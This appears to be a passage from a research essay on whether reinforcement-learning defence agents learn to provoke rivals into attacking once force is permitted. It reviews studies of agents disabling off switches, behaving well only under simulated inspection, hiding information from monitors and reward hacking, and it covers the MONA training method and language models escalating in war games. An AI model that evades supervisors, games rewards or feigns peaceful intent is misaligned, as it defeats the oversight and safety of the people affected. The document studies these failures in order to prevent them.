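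$$\mathcal{P}_A(\text{force} \mid \pi, s) = \begin{cases} \pi(\text{force} \mid s) & \text{if the rival has attacked} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The function takes the whole policy as an input, so it can also describe a supervisor who inspects the agent before letting it act.

Langlois and Everitt use influence diagrams to distinguish two ways of getting round a filter. An algorithm has an *adversarial state incentive* if it favours policies that lead to states where the filter interferes less, for instance by disabling an off switch. It has an *adversarial policy incentive* if it favours policies that get past the filter in the present state, for instance by looking harmless to the supervisor. Goading a rival into attacking would result from an adversarial state incentive, because the attack moves the agent from a state where the filter blocks force to one where it doesn't. Their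 paper covers interruptions, constraints and damage to the agent, but not attacks by a rival, so the claims about goading below are inferred from their results.

### Four algorithms and the same permission

*Q-learning* estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring, assuming the agent will take the best action in every later state. It picks that action from the full list, including actions the filter would block. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning therefore converges to the policy that would be optimal if there were no filter.

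Suppose that disabling the server of a peaceful rival also brings the gain $g$ = 8. An agent that ignores the filter then values peace at 8 and an attack at 6, because only an attack causes damage. It estimates the value of keeping quiet at 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.8 and the value of goading at 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 8 − 0.5 = 6.3, so it keeps quiet. It would do so for any $g$, because it expects to gain $g$ whether or not the rival attacks. But the filter stops it from disabling the server whenever the rival is peaceful, so its actual average is 0.6.

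*Sarsa* values a later state by the action the agent takes there under its current policy. With a filter, the action the policy chooses can differ from the one the agent carries out, so Sarsa has two versions. *Virtual Sarsa* uses the chosen action and converges to the same policy as Q-learning. *Empirical Sarsa* uses the action carried out, so it allows for the filter in later states but not in the present one. It correctly values peace at 0 and an attack at 6, and it goads, but it still tries to strike in peace.

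*Evolution strategies* try out many variants of a policy and favour those that collect the most reward. They treat the environment as a black box, so they search for the policy that does best with the filter in place, which for the defence agent is one that goads others into attacking.

| Algorithm | Value of peace | Value of an attack | Keep quiet | Goad | Predicted conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
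| Q-learning | 8 | 6 | 7.8 | 6.3 | Keep quiet |
| Virtual Sarsa | 8 | 6 | 7.8 | 6.3 | Keep quiet |
| Empirical Sarsa | 0 | 6 | 0.6 | 3.1 | Goad |
| Evolution strategies | 0 | 6 | 0.6 | 3.1 | Goad |

Whether an algorithm adapts to the filter depends on which action it uses to value the next state. Leike and colleagues had earlier found that Sarsa adapts to such modifications and Q-learning ignores them. They suspected that this was because Sarsa is *on-policy*, meaning that it evaluates the policy the agent is following. But Virtual Sarsa is also on-policy and ignores the filter, so being on-policy does not explain the difference.

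### What the algorithms did in experiments

The experiment closest to goading uses an off switch. An agent crosses a grid to reach a goal, and a supervisor may stop it permanently on the way unless it first presses a button that disables the switch. Pressing the button earns nothing, but it takes the agent to states where nobody can interrupt it. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy learned to press it, while Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa did not. (Some runs of Virtual Sarsa wavered between the two strategies, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to unstable training.)

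A second grid contains a bottle of whisky. Drinking it gives the agent a small reward but replaces 90% of its later actions with random ones. The algorithms that had left the off switch alone drank the whisky, because they ignore interference with their actions, whether it comes from the switch or the whisky. The others avoided it.

The third experiment tests a supervisor who examines the policy itself. The agent chooses to do a task in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the one it didn't choose. In simulation, it earns 0 for completing the task and 1 for exploiting a flaw in the reward. In reality, it earns 2 and 3. When the agent enters reality, the supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation, and if it exploits the flaw there, aborts the real task for a reward of −3. Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 100 times, for 10 million steps each time, and got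 the same policy in all 100 runs:

- **Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa** chose reality and exploited the flaw in both places. The supervisor kept catching them, and their average reward was close to −3.
- **Empirical Sarsa** chose the simulation, where nobody would stop it, and exploited the flaw there for a reward close to 1.
- **The evolution strategy** behaved well in simulation and exploited the flaw in reality, which earned the most.

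Langlois and Everitt call the last policy a kind of "treacherous turn". A similar problem could affect any inquiry that tests a copy of the defence agent in a simulator to find out whether it meant to provoke an attack. Training that maximises reward against such an inquiry could produce an agent that provokes its real rival but not the simulated one, provided it can tell them apart.

They consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite the low reward, because these agents make the flaw in the reward obvious. A defence agent trained this way would have a similar advantage, because its log would fill with blocked attempts to disable a peaceful rival's server, whereas the goading agent uses force only when the rules allow it. But only the filter protects the rival. If it failed 1% of the time, a quiet agent would strike an innocent rival in 0.9% of episodes.

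### When the filter never leaks

The convergence proofs for Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa require the agent to take every action in every state repeatedly. The agent did this in the supervisor experiment because the policies included some random exploration. The simulated copy failed to exploit the flaw about 7% of the time, so the agent could sometimes successfully exploit it in reality.

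A perfect defence permission violates this requirement because the agent never carries out a strike in peace. Q-learning then never updates its estimate for that action, which stays at its initial value. Programmers often choose this value without much thought, but here it would determine whether the agent provokes attacks. If it is 0, peace looks worth 0 and the agent learns to goad, whereas the agent keeps quiet if it is above 5.

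To make Q-learning reliably ignore the permission, the designer would have to let some unprovoked strikes succeed in a simulator. The agent would then learn that unprovoked strikes earn reward, which is an uncomfortable thing to teach it. Training without a filter and adding one only at deployment should have the same effect for all four algorithms, as long as the agent stops learning when the filter is added.

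The result also depends on what the software records. Langlois and Everitt point out that if it logs the action the policy chose instead of the one the agent carried out, the interference becomes part of the environment. With Q-learning, the defence agent then learns that choosing force in peace achieves nothing, and it goads its rival. An engineer could make this change while tidying up the logs, without knowing that it affects how the agent treats its rival.

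An algorithm that ignores the permission to use force would also ignore a forfeiture rule that withdraws it. That does no harm if the agent has no other reason to goad the rival. But the careless agent, which gains 2 from conduct that happens to anger the rival, would continue that conduct no matter how reliable the inquiry was, because it would always expect to be able to defend itself.

Developers mostly train language models with *policy-gradient* methods, which raise the probability of actions that precede high rewards. Langlois and Everitt tested one of these, REINFORCE, in a game with three actions worth 1, 0 and −1 and a filter that favoured whichever actions the policy made least likely. The evolution strategy learned to exploit this filter and averaged 0.55, while Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa averaged −0.46. REINFORCE averaged −0.54 and behaved differently from all of them.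 Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of its behaviour to later work.

The permission is an easier case because the filter never alters the first decision. REINFORCE compares the total rewards that follow goading and keeping quiet, so it should learn to goad, though probably not at once. An untrained agent that responds with force to only half of all attacks gets an average of −2 from an attack, so goading initially earns less than keeping quiet. Goading becomes worthwhile once the agent strikes back after more than 69% of attacks. If the agent has stopped trying both options for its first decision by then, it may never discover this. That offers little reassurance about a language model that knows the rule, because it might work out without trial and error that being attacked is to its advantage.

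### Training each step separately

All the routes to goading above rely on the first decision getting credit for the later strike. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method that withholds this credit. The method targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through a sequence of steps its designers would not want, at least two of which are needed together.

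The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. The training optimises each action only for its immediate reward $r^I$ plus an approval reward $r^A$, which is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_{\pi}\big(r^I(s_i,\pi(s_i)) + r^A(s_i,\pi(s_i))\big)$$

The agent can still carry out long plans, but only those whose steps each look useful to the overseer. The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. Farquhar and colleagues (2025) use the graphical criterion for instrumental control to show that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while one trained with MONA has an incentive to control only the immediate result and the approval.

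For the defence agent, the attack and the strike come after the first step. Goading therefore has an immediate reward of −0.5, and the agent goads only if the overseer's approval makes up for it. Like a path-specific objective that ignores every effect of the attack, this cuts the damage path along with the permission path, so the overseer has to supply the reason for avoiding attacks. At $g$ = 8, different overseers would produce these scores:

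| How the overseer judges the first step | Quiet | Goad | Goad with an unrelated benefit of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives no approval either way | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Forecasts the damage and the gain from force | 0.6 | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| Forecasts the damage as if force were never allowed | −1.0 | −6.5 | −5.5 |
| Does the same but fails to recognise the provocation | −1.0 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

The second row shows how much the result depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues (2025) prove that MONA produces an optimal policy if the approval equals the future reward of an optimal policy. For the defence agent, an optimal policy goads. An overseer who works for the company and values the rival's losses might well approve of goading.

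MONA has a clear advantage when the overseer misses a provocation. Under a forfeiture rule, if investigators rarely recognise a neglected machine as bait, the agent gains more by baiting an attack than by not provoking one. MONA removes this incentive because it gives the agent no credit for the strike that the bait makes possible. The agent may still neglect the machine to save effort, or provoke the rival for some other immediate benefit, as in the table's last row.

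The method also requires steps that the overseer can judge. If the agent writes one program that taunts the rival and automatically strikes back, and training treats the whole sequence as a single step, the agent again has an incentive to provoke an attack. The agent might also persuade the overseer that mocking the rival is good marketing. Farquhar and colleagues (2025) acknowledge more generally that MONA doesn't prevent reward hacking within one step and leaves an incentive to manipulate the source of the approval.

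### Tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues (2025) compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same rewards in each comparison. In one of the two environments that used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write trivial tests. For a sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests. These results held across ten training runs for each method.

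In the other, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and the applicant's finances only 70% of the time. An agent that ignored nationality could therefore average at most 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. The agent given ordinary training scored higher by hiding the nationality in the tone of the summary, where a monitor missed it. The agent trained with MONA stayed at about 0.4, and changing the stated nationality made little difference to its decisions.

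The third environment resembles goading most closely. On a small grid, an agent is meant to push one box into a hole, where a camera detects it and ends the game. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push in both boxes and score twice. Blocking the camera brings no reward itself and takes extra steps, each with a small penalty, so it is worthwhile only because it allows the agent to score again later. An agent trained with MONA did not learn to block the camera, while agents whose training counted rewards further into the future did. In another test, MONA training started from a policy that always blocked the camera and removed that behaviour, which suggests that it might also correct a defence agent that already goads.

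The protection failed when approval depended on outcomes. In the loan task, the researchers let a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used the result as approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy. An overseer who judged provocation by simulating the conflict and adding up the company's gains would also teach the defence agent to provoke attacks.

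MONA also gives up good strategies that the overseer can't understand. Farquhar and colleagues (2025) use the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which top players first thought was a blunder and understood to be brilliant only after the game. They don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose reward hacking developers could still detect and correct. They also don't claim that MONA is guaranteed to work, since a short-sighted agent may take the first step of a harmful plan by accident. Their one experiment with two competing agents, a series of auctions, was inconclusive. They expected ordinary training to produce collusion and MONA to prevent it, but neither method led to stable collusion. MONA therefore remains untested against a strategy that works by changing what another party does.

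Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the camera result using the original team's released data, without repeating the full training. Ordinary training ended with 91.5% reward hacking, while MONA ended with none and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with approval learned from examples. The best agent trained this way still never hacked the reward, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

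This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. The new runs were also short, at most 3,072 training steps compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. Whether learned approval is safe matters a great deal for a defence agent, because nobody can supply perfect approval for every action that might anger a rival.

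### Language models in simulated conflicts

Several experiments have put language models in charge of rival countries. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played leaders in a nuclear crisis. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn, both sides simultaneously announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announced intention. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

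The models sometimes signalled peaceful intentions while preparing to attack. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and no model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal. GPT-5.2 lost all its games without a deadline but won 75% of those with one, so a model that doesn't provoke its rival in one scenario may do so in another. The simulation also had a small chance of replacing a chosen action with a more aggressive one, without telling the opponent it was an accident. This is an action modification in Langlois and Everitt's sense, but it makes force more likely instead of blocking it.

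In an earlier experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024), eight agents acted for different countries over 14 simulated days. They chose from 27 options, from negotiating to starting a conflict, and the scenario began in peace, with an invasion or with a cyber-attack. All five language models were prone to sudden escalation, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). GPT-4-Base, the only one not trained on human feedback, was the most prone. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) adds that arms races developed even from neutral starting conditions.

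*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulates a dispute over Greenland and compares how models behave with and without a prompt that encourages coercion. Across 108,427 recorded actions, Kimi K2.6 escalated most and Claude Opus 4.7 least. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) examines legal and moral risks in models' military decisions during a conflict among six fictional nations.

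*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) comes closer to a locked action, because a country must publicly arm its nuclear weapons before it can launch them. But a country can choose to arm them without being attacked. The researchers scripted the first nine rounds, including the arming, and let the model decide only the tenth, because they were testing whether the prompt's language affected its choice. The model therefore had no chance to take one step to unlock another.

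None of these simulations seems to have blocked force until an attack occurred. A model that can strike at any time doesn't need a pretext, so its escalation doesn't show whether it would provoke an attack to gain permission to strike.

A direct test would place the same agent in a simulated network with and without the defence permission and set $g$ to 0, 2, 4 and 8 in different runs. The rival would be a script that attacks a quiet agent with probability 0.1 and a goading one with probability 0.6. The instructions would list the provocative actions among many others without suggesting a reason to use them. An agent that maximises reward should start goading between $g$ = 2 and $g$ = 4, but only if it has the permission. Other runs, in which goading has no effect on the rival, would identify models that goad for reasons other than provoking an attack. Researchers could test each model as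 released and again after training in the simulator, with ordinary reinforcement learning and with MONA. About 140 runs per setting would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in goading from 5% to 15% of runs.
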